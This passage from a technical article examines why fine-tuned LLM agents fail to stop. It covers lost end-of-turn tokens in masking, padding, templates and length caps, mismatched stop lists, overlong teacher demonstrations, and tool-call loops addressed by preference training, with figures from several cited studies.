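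The most direct use of a selective mask against over-exploration would be to mask the calls an agent made after it had enough information. Suppose the first eight of 20 calls were necessary. Masking the other 12 leaves eight continue decisions and one stop, which raises the learned stop rate from 4.8 to 11 per cent for an agent that can't tell its turns apart. An agent that can tell them apart learns to continue during the first eight calls and to stop after the twentieth, but gets no training signal for the turns in between, when it should have stopped. Cutting the run after the eighth call, as JET does, puts the stop example at the point where the agent has enough information.

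## Stop signals lost or mismatched in data preparation

A halting weight can't help if the loss includes no stop signals. Developers choose the masks described above deliberately, but routine data preparation can also remove stop signals by accident.

The model may keep writing past the end of a turn if training excludes the end-of-turn token from the loss. If the training examples lack the final turn, the model may end every turn correctly but never end the run.

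### Padding that hides the end token

Training software usually processes several trajectories at once and needs them to be the same length, so it fills the shorter ones with a padding token, which it masks. If a model comes without a padding token, Hugging Face's trainer pads with the end token.

Reusing the end token as padding is harmless if the software masks by position, as Hugging Face's documentation describes, because only the filler after each trajectory drops out of the loss. But software that masks every copy of the padding token also masks the real end tokens. Suppose the timeout run, with 730 tokens, shares a batch with a run of 1,000. The software adds 270 end tokens as filler, then masks both the filler and the three end tokens that closed the model's turns. The loss still covers 107 of the 110 tokens it should, so nothing looks wrong during training.

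As a result, the model never ends its turn. Base models are most at risk because they have only learned to continue text, not to end chat turns. A model with earlier chat training may still end its turns.

The run can also continue because the model doesn't end its turn. After answering "30 seconds", the model might invent a follow-up question and call a tool to answer it. A scaffold that searches the whole output for tool calls will then run the call and continue.

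### Templates and masks that omit the closing token

A chat template is a small program that converts a list of messages into a single text with control tokens. To restrict the loss to the model's own messages, Hugging Face's trainer needs a template that marks where the model's text begins and ends. The trainer supplies suitable templates for well-known model families, but developers have to check the others themselves. If the end marker comes just before the end-of-turn token instead of just after it, that token is excluded from the loss in every turn, which has the same effect as the padding fault.

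A template can also omit the closing token after the last message only. The model then learns to close its tool calls but not its answers, so it may work normally until it has given its answer, then keep writing until it reaches the length limit. Conversion software can cause similar gaps. For example, AgentTune drops the events in agent logs that mark a turn as complete, which is harmless only if the template adds the closing token back.

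### Length caps that cut off the final turn

Long trajectories need a lot of memory, so training software limits their length. Hugging Face's trainer keeps only the first 1,024 tokens by default. The timeout run would fit, but most real agent runs would lose their final turn, which contains the only stop signal. A model trained only on the remaining tool calls would probably never end its run.

The number of stops that survive depends on the cap. In an invented dataset, equal numbers of runs make 10, 20 and 40 tool calls. The instructions and question take 900 tokens, each call takes 120, each observation takes 380, and the final turn takes 400, so the runs are 6,300, 11,300 and 21,300 tokens long. The table shows how many decisions remain in the loss for one run of each length, and its last column gives the stop rate that an agent learns if it can't tell its turns apart.

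| Cap in tokens | Runs that keep their stop | Tool calls left | Stops left | Learned stop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 70 | 3 | 4.1% |
| 16,384 | 10 and 20 calls | 61 | 2 | 3.2% |
| 12,288 | 10 and 20 calls | 53 | 2 | 3.6% |
| 8,192 | 10 calls | 40 | 1 | 2.4% |
| 4,096 | None | 21 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the token cap can raise the stop rate. Going from 16,384 to 12,288 tokens does so because it cuts eight more tool calls from the longest run, whose stop the higher cap had already removed.

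The cap also changes where the stops occur. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, the only remaining stop comes after 10 calls, and the data contain no decisions after the 15th. The agent might learn that runs are short, or it might learn to continue in any long run, but the calculation doesn't show which.

Developers can avoid the problem by leaving out runs that don't fit. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, this leaves one stop for every 10 calls, a stop rate of 9.1 per cent, but the agent learns only from short tasks. Some software can instead split long runs. This keeps the final turn but separates it from the question and the early observations, so the agent learns to answer without seeing what the user asked.

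### What happened when researchers varied the cap

*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* tests four caps on the same data. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 59,400 completed runs by DeepSeek-V3.2, then gave each trained model eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs.

| Cap in tokens | Training time | Tasks solved at least once | Successful attempts |
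|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 10.2 hours | 24 | 78 |
| 8,192 | 21.7 hours | 25 | 97 |
| 12,288 | 35.4 hours | 29 | 111 |
| 16,384 | 50.8 hours | 26 | 110 |

Some truncation helped. The model with the 12,288-token cap solved more tasks than the one with the 16,384-token cap, had almost the same number of successful attempts, and took 30 per cent less time to train.

The researchers report that agents trained with the short caps gave up after an error instead of repairing it. The agents didn't run forever, perhaps partly because many stops survived the caps. The sizes of the subsets they later selected imply that about 39,000 trajectories, or 66 per cent, were longer than 8,192 tokens. At that cap, roughly 20,000 runs still included their endings, compared with 1,000 in Choi and colleagues' whole training set. Because these were the shorter runs, they could also have taught the agent to stop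 early.

The evidence of early stopping at the shortest cap is mixed, though. On a task involving the text editor Vim, the model trained with a 4,096-token cap took an average of 28.3 turns per attempt, more than twice as many as the model trained with an 8,192-token cap.

The longest cap, 16,384 tokens, seems to have made agents too persistent. Successful runs averaged 12.7 turns with it, compared with 10.8 with the 12,288-token cap. On a task that required a web scraper, the agent often wrote a working script, noticed a minor formatting problem, and then got stuck in repeated corrections or broke the script. The agent failed to stop in the strict sense, because it already had a finished result.

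In the invented dataset, the stop rate is also lower with the longer cap, but the cap may not be the cause here. The researchers prove that a longer cap helps a model imitate the demonstrations by showing it more of the late turns, but also hinders it because these turns are more varied and therefore harder to learn. They say that this result doesn't explain the excess persistence. They also don't report how many runs hit a limit, so the study can't show how the non-termination rate depends on the cap.

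Training with a long cap didn't always make agents persist too long. The researchers also trained in two stages, first on all trajectories with a cap of 8,192 tokens and then only on the longer ones with a cap of 16,384. This raised successful attempts from 110 to 123, and to 126 when the second stage used only the 75 per cent of trajectories whose later parts the first-stage model predicted best. When the second stage used only the best-predicted half, the agent repaired a software installation in 9.9 turns on average instead of 17.5, and both versions succeeded every time. But that agent failed all eight attempts at the Vim task, while the one-stage agent succeeded in three.

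### When the model and the serving program expect different end tokens

A serving program halts generation only when the model produces a token on the program's stop list. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares these lists across several model families. The base version of Qwen3 lists only an end-of-text token, while the chat-trained version also lists the end-of-turn token. In Llama 3.2, the list grows from one token in the base version to three in the chat-trained version.

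If a developer fine-tunes the base version of Qwen3 on agent runs but keeps its original stop list, the model learns to close its turns with the end-of-turn token, but the program ignores that token and lets the model continue. The turn again never ends, and after a tool call the model may write the tool's result itself. Hugging Face warns about this mismatch for a Qwen2.5 base model and tells developers to set the end token explicitly.

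In SFT, correcting the list should be enough, because training directly raises the probability of the end token in the demonstrations, however low it was before. Yang and colleagues show that it isn't enough in on-policy distillation, the teacher-and-student method that Kong and colleagues used. They used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model as the student and a chat-trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher, on single-turn mathematics without tools.

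The student ended its answers with the end-of-text token, but the teacher preferred the end-of-turn token. For each token $y$ that the student writes, the training signal is

$$
A = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y) - \log p_{\text{student}}(y)
$$

Suppose the student gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.8. The teacher stops with a different token, so it gives end-of-text 0.001 and end-of-turn 0.9. The signal for the end-of-text token is $\ln(0.001/0.8) \approx -6.7$, so training makes the student less likely to stop, although both models put most of their probability on a token that ends the answer. In the experiment, the student's probability of producing its own end token fell from about 0.8 to almost zero. Many answers ran to the length limit, often long after the student had found the correct result.

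Adding the teacher's token to the stop list made almost no difference, because the student gave that token a probability of about $10^{-11}$ and so practically never wrote it. Summing the probabilities of all end tokens and treating them as a single action, however, greatly reduced the excess length for Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. In the example, this changes the signal to $\ln(0.901/0.8) \approx +0.12$, which slightly encourages stopping. Gemma's base and chat versions have the same stop list but tend to end with different tokens from it, so comparing the lists would not have revealed the mismatch.

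Even with the correction, answers from another model, K2-Horizon-7B, grew to the limit late in training, and the researchers don't know why. They also warn against applying the correction to agents unchanged. One end token may hand control to a tool while another ends the response. A model that learns to treat the two as the same could lose a distinction the scaffold relies on.

### A training run with several faults at once

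*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can build the systems that train other agents. In one task, the agents had 12 hours to improve GLM-4.7-Flash as a coding agent through reinforcement learning. The rules prohibited supervised fine-tuning (SFT). One submission, by MiniMax M3 working in OpenAI's Codex program, made the model much worse.

In 74 of the trained model's 100 attempts at software repair, at least one turn reached the limit of 8,192 tokens without a tool call, compared with 24 before training. Zhou and colleagues report that the model's reasoning often failed to end. Successful repairs fell from 33 to 9.

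The training text joined the model's turns without the tool outputs between them, so each turn directly followed the previous tool call. This could teach a model to keep writing where it should hand over to a tool. The result doesn't show how much damage the missing outputs did, because other parts of the training could also have contributed. The learning rate was high, and almost all of the runs came from the untrained model rather than updated versions. Of the 72 runs used for training, 26 were cancelled attempts that counted as failures, which can make even their well-formed endings less likely.

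Another task in the benchmark links unfinished output more closely to data preparation. Here the agents trained a small Llama base model on texts of their choice before a fixed stage of reinforcement learning. Several of the resulting models wrote long reasoning that they often didn't finish within 16,384 tokens. One reached that limit on 78 per cent of its answers to a mathematics test.

Zhou and colleagues trace this to several errors across the submissions. Some agents packed reasoning texts together without preventing the model from reading across their boundaries, or split them into pieces of about 4,000 tokens. Others cut texts off before the answer and added an end token. In agent data, this false stop signal can cause the opposite problem, ending runs too early. If the cut falls mid-reasoning, the model may learn to end a turn there without a tool call, which many scaffolds would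 accept as the final answer.

### Counting the stops before training

Developers can find most of these faults by inspecting a batch just before it enters training, after templating, truncation and padding. Hugging Face's software labels every token excluded from the loss with −100. Developers can then remove those tokens, convert the rest back to text with control tokens visible, and count the closing tokens and the final turns that contain a stop decision.

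In the timeout example, this should give three closing tokens and one stop. The next table shows the counts for 300 runs from the invented dataset, 100 of each length, with one end-of-turn token per turn.

| Data preparation | Closing tokens in the loss | Stops in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with no cap | 7,300 | 300 |
| Mask removes every closing token | 0 | 300 |
| Template omits the token after the answer | 7,000 | 300 |
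| Cap of 8,192 tokens | 4,100 | 100 |

If a scaffold ends runs through a stop tool, calls to that tool count as the stops. The check should include the longest trajectories, because a random batch may contain only runs that fit under the length cap. If both counts are correct but the trained model still doesn't end its turns, the next step is to compare the closing token in the batch with the serving program's stop list.

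## Demonstrations that run longer than the task needs

An agent can learn the stop decision well and still run too long, because the agent it learned from did. Developers usually keep a recorded run if its answer is correct, even if some of its calls were unnecessary. Suppose the teacher in the timeout example always opens six more files after it finds the line with the 30-second timeout. Every recorded run ends in a clear stop, but a student that copies these runs perfectly also opens six more files. Developers can't detect the problem from the loss, because the loss is lowest for a student that copies the unnecessary calls too.

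JET's training demonstrations run longer than the tasks need, since Choi and colleagues found that forced answers stopped improving while Claude was still exploring. It is still unclear whether student models run too long because their teachers stopped late or for some other reason.

### How to tell a late teacher from a weak student

The simplest test is to compare how many tool calls the student and teacher make on the same questions. A student that copied the teacher's habit of stopping late should make about as many calls as the teacher, while one that only weakly learned when to stop should make more.

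An agent with a constant stop rate can average as many calls as a faithful copy of the teacher, so telling them apart requires comparing calls question by question. If the teacher makes 10 calls on easy questions and 30 on hard ones, the faithful copy does the same, while the agent with the constant rate averages 20 on both.

A student may also copy the teacher's timing but search less well, and so need more calls to find the same evidence. To rule this out, researchers can show the student the teacher's recorded run up to each turn and measure the probability that the student would stop there. The table shows both tests applied to an invented case in which the teacher has enough information after 8 calls and stops after 20, with a limit of 30 turns.

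| Student | Calls in its own run | Where it stops on the teacher's record |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the teacher's timing | 20 | After call 20 |
| Copies the timing but needs 14 calls to find the evidence | 26 | After call 20 |
| Constant stop rate of 1/21, sampled | 20 on average without a limit, widely spread | Equally likely after every call |
| Constant stop rate of 1/21, greedy decoding | Reaches the limit | Nowhere |

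None of the experiments below used the teacher's record in this way, so they can only partly separate the explanations.

### Why a small model may continue after good demonstrations

A small model may not learn when to stop even if its teacher stops at the right moment. The teacher stops because it judges the evidence sufficient, but the recorded run often contains only the evidence and the stop, without that judgement. The small model may be unable to make the judgement itself.

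Suppose every demonstration makes exactly five necessary calls and then answers. The student model can detect when it has enough evidence on 70 per cent of questions, but on the other 30 per cent it can't distinguish one turn from another. On those questions it learns to stop with probability one in six, because only one of the six turns in each demonstration is an answer. Greedy decoding picks the more likely action, which is always another call, so the student continues until it reaches the limit, even though the demonstrations contain no unnecessary calls.

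*MENTOR* (Choi, Song and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from JET's, gives an example of a small model that lacks this judgement. The question defines $g(x)$ as the square root of $x$ and $t(x)$ as $3 - g(x)$, and asks for $t(g(16))$, which is 1. The larger model, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen, requested two square roots and a subtraction in a single turn, then answered 1. Qwen3-8B made the same three calls one at a time and had the correct value after the third.

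It then made two more calls to check. In one it subtracted the numbers in the wrong order and got −1, and in the other it dropped a sign and got 5. With three conflicting results, it gave the latest one, 5, as its answer.

The researchers picked this single example to illustrate a pattern. The small model also appears to be the released version, before any training on the larger model's runs, so the example doesn't show that SFT causes the problem. It does show that, before training, a student can lack the judgement that its demonstrations rely on.

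Extra calls are also riskier for a small model. In the same study, 31.6 per cent of the small model's tool calls were invalid, compared with 1.7 per cent of the large model's. The small model's accuracy was normally 73.2 per cent but 43.4 per cent when a call failed, while the large model lost only half a point. Some of this drop may be because calls fail more often on hard questions. Still, a student that copies a strong teacher's habit of double-checking probably loses more accuracy from it than the teacher does.

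The study also comes close to testing the effect of demonstration length. The teacher's runs were consistently short, but after SFT on them, Qwen2.5-7B still varied widely in how many calls it made per question, and some of its runs were very long. A model that had copied the teacher faithfully would not have done this. However, the training seems to have changed Qwen2.5-7B little in any respect, since its average accuracy in mathematics rose only from 21.3 to 22.5 per cent. The long runs may be behaviour that the model already had and that SFT failed to remove.

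### Training on short runs and on long ones

If students copy their teachers' timing, longer demonstrations should produce longer runs. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *InfoAgent* with agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. They split demonstrations from OpenAI's o3 model into runs with fewer than 10 tool calls and runs with at least 10, then trained a separate copy of the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on each group.

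Both agents could read at most 32,000 tokens and had to give an answer in every run. The table shows their accuracy, their average number of calls, and the share of runs that used up the available context.

| Benchmark | Demonstrations | Accuracy | Calls | Ran out of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Under 10 calls | 2.8% | 8.8 | 5% |
| BrowseComp | 10 or more | 7.1% | 37.1 | 80% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | Under 10 calls | 5.9% | 4.0 | 3% |
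| BrowseComp-ZH | 10 or more | 15.6% | 33.1 | 71% |
| WebWalkerQA | Under 10 calls | 36.2% | 5.6 | 2% |
| WebWalkerQA | 10 or more | 47.2% | 24.1 | 33% |

On the same BrowseComp questions, the agent trained on long runs made four times as many tool calls, and the context limit cut off most of its runs. The choice of demonstrations has a large effect on whether an agent stops.

But the result doesn't show that the student copied the teacher's timing. Stops are a smaller share of the turns in long runs, so an agent that learned too little to tell its turns apart would also run longer after training on them.

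Runs with many calls usually come from harder questions, so the second agent learned from harder questions as well as longer runs. Also, in their main SFT run, Zhang and colleagues cut off any sequence longer than 32,000 tokens. If they did so here too, the longest runs lost their final turns, including the stop. Some runs in the dataset have more than 100 calls, and these fit only if each call and its result average no more than about 330 tokens. Nearly all the runs cut off before the stop would be in the second group, so truncation could explain some of that agent's excess.

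Zhang and colleagues recommend adding a small proportion of short demonstrations to the long ones, but they don't test different proportions. Their main SFT agent, trained on the whole dataset, scored 4.7 per cent on BrowseComp, 17.0 on BrowseComp-ZH and 41.5 on WebWalkerQA. On two of the three benchmarks, it scored lower than the agent trained only on long demonstrations, although the evaluation settings may have differed.

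Adding a small proportion of short runs would barely change the average stop rate. If 10 per cent of the runs have 5 calls and the rest have 25, stops make up 4.2 per cent of decisions, compared with 3.8 per cent when every run has 25. If adding short runs works, it is probably because the student learns from the contrast between cases where little evidence was enough and cases where it wasn't.

### Rewriting long runs as short ones

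A cleaner test is to shorten the demonstrations while keeping the questions the same. JET did this by truncating runs, but truncation alone barely reduced Qwen's tool calls and increased Ministral's. This is evidence against overlong demonstrations as the main cause, but it is not decisive because the cuts were imprecise.

Cao, Sathe and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents*, had the teacher model, GPT-4.1, rewrite its own runs. The eight student models, which had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, learned from the teacher's successful runs on mathematics problems and on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document.

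After SFT, the students repeated failed searches and calculations much more than the teacher did, even on training questions for which they had seen a successful run. The students can't have copied this behaviour from the teacher, so demonstrations that run too long don't explain it.

For the rewriting experiment, Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 every HotpotQA run with at least four steps and asked for a more concise solution to the same question. This reduced the average length from 4.98 steps to 2.65. The table gives the students' accuracy on 500 questions, with the researchers' own method, ProD, in the last column.

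| Model | SFT on original runs | SFT on shortened runs | ProD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 66.6% | 66.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.6% | 62.0% | 67.0% |

Cutting the long demonstrations nearly in half changed the result by one or two questions. At least on this benchmark, the removed steps were not worth learning from. The comparison covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the students also stopped sooner.

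Rewriting has a weakness that truncation avoids. When GPT-4.1 solved a question again, it already had the answer and the searches that had led to it, so it could go straight to the right page. The new run doesn't include that earlier information. A student trained only on the short run may learn to stop after two or three steps without learning how to find the evidence that quickly.

ProD instead trains the student on the difference between its own runs and the teacher's. For each training question, the student, starting from the SFT version, produces a run $\tilde\tau$ to compare with the teacher's run $\tau$. The main part of the loss is

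$$
-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|\tau|}\log p_\theta(\tau) - \frac{\beta}{|\tilde\tau|}\log p_\theta(\tilde\tau) - f\right)
$$

Here $|\tau|$ and $|\tilde\tau|$ are the lengths in tokens, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the teacher's run becomes more probable per token than the student's. The margin $f$ grows when the student repeats itself more than the teacher did and when its answer is wrong, so training penalizes those runs most. Cao and colleagues add the standard SFT loss to keep the teacher's runs probable.

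Across the eight students, ProD reduced the average number of turns from 4.14 to 3.66 and token use by 21 per cent. Accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points on the benchmarks the students had trained for. These improvements came with the original demonstrations, which suggests that the students themselves caused much of the excess length. But the margin measures repetition, so it would largely fail to detect an agent that keeps opening new but irrelevant files.

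Correctness alone was a poor criterion for choosing which runs to train on. When the researchers gave two of the SFT students another round of SFT on their own correct runs, repetition increased in all four combinations of model and task, and average accuracy didn't improve.

### Keeping only the shortest correct run

Developers who collect several runs per question can also keep only the shortest correct ones, as the OPPO AI Agent Team (2026) did in *Search More, Think Less*. Most questions in the team's training data had one definite answer, and DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied the demonstrations for these.

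This kind of selection can remove many unnecessary calls. Suppose a question requires 8 calls and the teacher adds between 0 and 12 more, with every number equally likely. On average, a random run contains 6 unnecessary calls, and the shortest of four contains about 2. The teacher made every call in that shortest run without having seen the answer, so selection avoids the weakness of rewriting.

However, the shortest correct run may be a lucky one. If the teacher guesses correctly after 3 calls in one of its four attempts, choosing the shortest run keeps the guess and discards the three runs that found the evidence. The student then learns to answer from insufficient information. Developers could guard against this by checking that the text the teacher read supports its answer.

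The team did not train a comparison agent without this selection, so the effect on the finished agent is unknown. With up to 100 steps allowed, the OPPO agent averaged 60.4 steps on BrowseComp, while a competing agent, MiroThinker, averaged 206 and scored slightly lower. But the OPPO agent made 3.5 tool calls per step and MiroThinker made one, so both made a little over 200 calls per question. The "shortest" demonstrations were those with the fewest rounds of interaction, and the team also required its demonstrations to average at least three calls per step. A developer who wants fewer calls would have to count calls when choosing demonstrations.

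Choosing short runs also didn't make the agent stop on questions it couldn't answer. When the team varied the limit from 50 to 300 steps, the median successful run stayed about the same length, but the median failed run was almost as long as the limit allowed. With a limit of 300 steps, the agent failed on 51.4 per cent of questions, so at least roughly a quarter of all its runs must have ended at or near the limit.

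A plausible reason is that the team kept only correct runs as demonstrations for these questions, so the agent saw many stops after a successful search but none in which the teacher gave up. The reinforcement learning that followed left a similar gap, because the team excluded some failed runs that were very long or reached the maximum number of turns. An agent trained this way can learn to stop once it has the answer without learning to stop when it can't find one.

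A student's successful runs can even become shorter than its reference solutions, as they did in *DART-SD* (2026), which trains Qwen3-8B in five rounds of SFT. Between the first round and the fifth, these runs fell from an average of 4.23 tool calls to 3.55, while the score rose. The averages leave out failed runs, though, where an agent that can't stop would be most likely to appear.

### Whether long demonstrations teach persistence

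Shortening demonstrations may reduce accuracy, because some questions need 40 calls and an agent that has only seen short runs may give up on them. In the *InfoAgent* comparison, the agent that learned from long runs was right about two and a half times as often on both versions of BrowseComp and scored 11 points higher on WebWalkerQA. It was poor at stopping, but a developer who cares only about accuracy would choose it.

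The benefit depends on how hard the questions are. Zhang and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to two agents, only one of which had first been fine-tuned on o3's runs. On BrowseComp, the fine-tuned agent made 33.5 calls and had an accuracy of 10.0 per cent, while the other made 9.7 calls and had an accuracy of 3.0 per cent. On Xbench, where both agents did far better, the fine-tuned agent made 16.5 calls and the other made 6.8, but the fine-tuned agent's accuracy was only 2 points higher.

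The OPPO agent showed the same pattern when its limit rose from 100 to 300 steps. Accuracy increased by 5 points on BrowseComp, but by only 0.9 points on GAIA and 1.6 on WebWalkerQA, where it already answered about three quarters of the questions. The improvement on BrowseComp also took about 90 more steps per question.

These results support keeping hard questions in the training data, but they don't show that a student benefits from calls the teacher made after it had enough information. Dropping all long runs removes necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones, along with the questions that need long runs. Choosing the shortest well-supported run for each question keeps a 40-call demonstration when the task needs 40 calls. The rewriting experiment suggests that shortening demonstrations need not reduce accuracy, but HotpotQA questions take only a few steps, so the experiment provides little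 evidence about tasks that require persistence.

Settling this would require varying the length of the demonstrations while keeping the tasks the same. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) has a suitable design, although it scores students by how many tasks they pass. It collects runs from four teachers on command-line tasks that all four solved, then trains the same students on each teacher's runs. To study stopping, a similar experiment could train one student on the longest successful run for each task and another on the shortest. If long runs come mainly from teachers that stop late, the second student's runs should be shorter than the first's by about as much as its demonstrations were. If they are barely shorter, the student is failing to recognise when it has enough, and shorter demonstrations alone won't fix that.

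## Loops, and training on the agent's own runs

Even a student trained on short, well-timed demonstrations can get stuck. A mistake can lead to a result that its teacher never saw, so it has no example to follow. If it repeats the call that produced that result, it may get the same result and face the same choice again.

Suppose an agent has a 3 per cent chance at each turn of making an error that takes it outside the demonstrations. Over 20 turns, the chance of at least one such error is $1 - 0.97^{20}$, or about 46 per cent. The training loss doesn't measure this risk, because it is calculated on the teacher's record, where all the earlier turns are the teacher's own.

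Successful runs seldom include examples of getting out of a loop. A strong teacher rarely makes the student's errors, so it rarely shows how to recover from them, and a developer who keeps only successful runs discards those in which the teacher got stuck for good. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that, after SFT, the students repeated failed searches far more than their teacher did.

### One loop, step by step

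*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CodeGym, a set of coding problems that agents solve through tool calls. Qwen3-8B has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool finds the next unvisited server from a given position, and another marks a server as visited.

| Point in the run | Call | Result or effect |
|---|---|---|
| After 13 earlier turns | Search from row 3, column 0 | Finds the server at row 3, column 0 |
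| After some useful work | Same search | Same server |
| Next call shown | Same search | Same server |
| Later | Mark that server as visited | The search can move on |

The search always returns the same server until the agent marks it, so the second and third searches give the agent no new information. Each call is well formed and returns a valid result, so the agent gets no error message as a warning.

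Chen and colleagues count a call as looping if an earlier call in the run had the same arguments and returned the same result. This leaves out retries that return something new, which a plain count of repeated calls would include. Their loop rate is the share of runs with at least one looping call, so it doesn't measure how often runs fail to terminate.

Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0 per cent of runs when its full history stayed in context. Most of the experiments instead compress the history once it passes about 4,096 tokens. The scaffold keeps the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and the model summarises the rest. Compression raised the loop rate to 57.3 per cent.

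These were released models that Chen and colleagues had not fine-tuned on agent runs, so the results don't show that SFT causes loops.

### Whether each repetition makes the next more likely

A common explanation is that loops reinforce themselves. Each repeated call becomes part of the text that the model reads next, and language models tend to continue patterns in their input. The repeated result also adds no information that would lead the model to choose differently.

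In CodeGym, loops become more common as a run goes on. With the full history, looping calls made up 2.3 per cent of the first five actions and 13.9 per cent of the 16th to 20th. With compression, the share rose from 4.1 to 42.8 per cent. This increase doesn't show that one repetition causes the next, because later in a run there are more earlier calls to repeat, and the runs that went smoothly have often finished.

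A more direct test found, however, that seeing the record of a call makes the agent less likely to repeat it a first time. Chen and colleagues took 300 histories and sampled the agent's next action with and without the record of its latest completed call. The agent repeated that call in 3.3 per cent of samples when it could see the record and in 48.8 per cent when it couldn't.

That effect seems to weaken as more text accumulates. At 150 points where the agent had looped, it repeated the call in 4.9 per cent of samples when the history ended just after the call's first run, but in 16.5 per cent when it had the full history up to the loop. None of these tests varied the number of earlier repetitions, so a third or fourth repetition could still make the next one more likely.

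Greedy decoding doesn't explain the loops either. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 raised the loop rate from 57.3 to 63.3 per cent.

### How DeLoop turns a loop into a training pair

DeLoop trains the agent on its own loops. For each looping call, it finds the first later action in the same run that is a different call and isn't looping. It then trains the model to prefer that action at the point where the model had looped.

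In the server example, the pair starts from the text the agent had read just before it repeated the search. The rejected action is the repeated search, and the chosen action is marking the server as visited. In another pair, the agent repeated a search for unvisited land, and the chosen action submits the answer and ends the run.

The training method is direct preference optimization (DPO). If $x$ is the text so far, $y^+$ the chosen action and $y^-$ the rejected one, the loss is

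$$
-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)
$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model, and $\beta$ (0.05 in this study) and $\sigma$ have the same roles as in ProD's loss. The loss falls when the chosen action gains probability relative to the rejected one.

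The calls and their results are enough to identify the pairs, so no one has to score the runs. Of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B, 82.6 per cent came from failed runs, which a developer who trains the agent to imitate only successful runs would have discarded. But a loop yields a pair only if the agent escapes it, so an agent that always repeats itself until the limit would supply no pairs.

### What preference training did that imitation didn't

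The table compares ways of training Qwen3-8B, all tested on 300 new tasks with compression.

| Training | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| SFT on runs that solved the task | 42.7% | 21.3% |
| SFT on runs made with the full history | 43.7% | 26.3% |
| SFT on DeLoop's chosen actions only | 37.7% | 21.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for looping | 15.0% | 24.7% |
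| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% |

SFT on the chosen actions is the most informative comparison, because it uses the same 8,000 situations as DeLoop. It showed the agent a way out of situations in which it had looped, but the agent still looped in 37.7 per cent of runs. So the problem can't be only that ordinary demonstrations lack such situations; imitation also gives the agent no example of what not to do.

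The chosen action matters too. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with a random action from the same history, the loop rate was 41.9 per cent.

Removing loops helped the larger models solve more tasks. Qwen3-14B's success rate rose from 45.1 to 52.3 per cent, and Qwen3-32B's from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Before training, runs with loops had failed more often than runs without them, but that alone couldn't show that loops cause failure, since hard tasks may cause both.

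Qwen3-8B's success rate hardly changed, and the agent escaped its loops largely by submitting an answer. At 250 points where the original model had looped, the share of next actions that submitted an answer rose from 3.6 to 24.0 per cent, while the share that matched the recorded way out of the loop stayed at about 20 per cent. The average number of actions per task fell from 15.00 to 4.67.

Many of the actions the trained agent no longer took had been useless. On 164 of the 300 tasks, the trained agent answered within four actions on average. It solved 30.1 per cent of its runs on these tasks with an average of 2.7 actions, while the original agent solved the same share with an average of 13.0.

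A low loop rate can also mean that an agent barely acts. Suppose an agent can't tell a repeat from a new action, and at least a quarter of its actions are repeats. If it averages half a repeat per run, it must average at most two actions per run. Chen and colleagues prove a result of this kind for the actions after the first compression. With a higher learning rate, their agent looped in only 0.7 per cent of runs, but it took just 1.60 actions per task and solved 19.3 per cent of tasks.

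At the standard settings, the agent became more selective. Looping calls fell from 24.9 to 2.5 per cent of its actions, while repeats that returned something new fell only from 10.6 to 5.8 per cent.

The benefit varies with the environment. One version also learned from loops in household games and command-line tasks. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, its loop rate fell from 96.5 to 83.5 per cent after training, but the share of tasks it solved also fell, from 3.5 to 1.5 per cent.

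### Why more imitation brings loops back

In a separate test, an agent looped in 6.5 per cent of runs after preference training. Chen and colleagues then applied SFT on successful runs, and the loop rate rose to 29.7 per cent. The average number of actions rose from 4.74 to 10.79, and success fell from 16.4 to 12.5 per cent. A final stage of preference training lowered the loop rate to 2.3 per cent and raised success to 21.1 per cent.

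The gradient of the loss suggests why. Preference training raises the chosen action and lowers the rejected one with the same weight, $\beta g$. The factor $g$ starts at one half and shrinks as the model comes to prefer the chosen action. Some developers add the standard SFT loss on the chosen action with a weight of $\alpha$, which strengthens only the upward push. If the chosen action has $|y^+|$ tokens, the downward push is then this fraction of the upward one:

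$$
\frac{\beta g}{\beta g + \alpha/|y^+|}
$$

The fraction is 1 without the extra term and 0 with SFT alone. For a 30-token action with $\alpha = 1$, the fraction starts at 0.43 and would fall to about 0.22 by the end of training, given how strongly the model in the experiment had come to prefer the chosen actions.

On the same 8,000 pairs, adding this term raised the loop rate from 6.1 to 27.0 per cent, which is between the rates for DeLoop and for SFT on the chosen actions. The logs record the average log-probability of each kind of action.

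| Training | Chosen action | Looping action |
|---|---|---|
| DeLoop | −44.0 to −51.1 | −40.6 to −132.6 |
| DeLoop with the SFT term | −43.6 to −3.1 | −40.4 to −28.7 |

In both cases, the model learned to strongly prefer the chosen action on the training pairs. But with the SFT term, the looping action also became more likely than before training, probably because the two actions share much of their wording, so training that makes one more likely partly does the same for the other. In a new situation, where the recorded way out of the loop may not apply, the model could still take the looping action.

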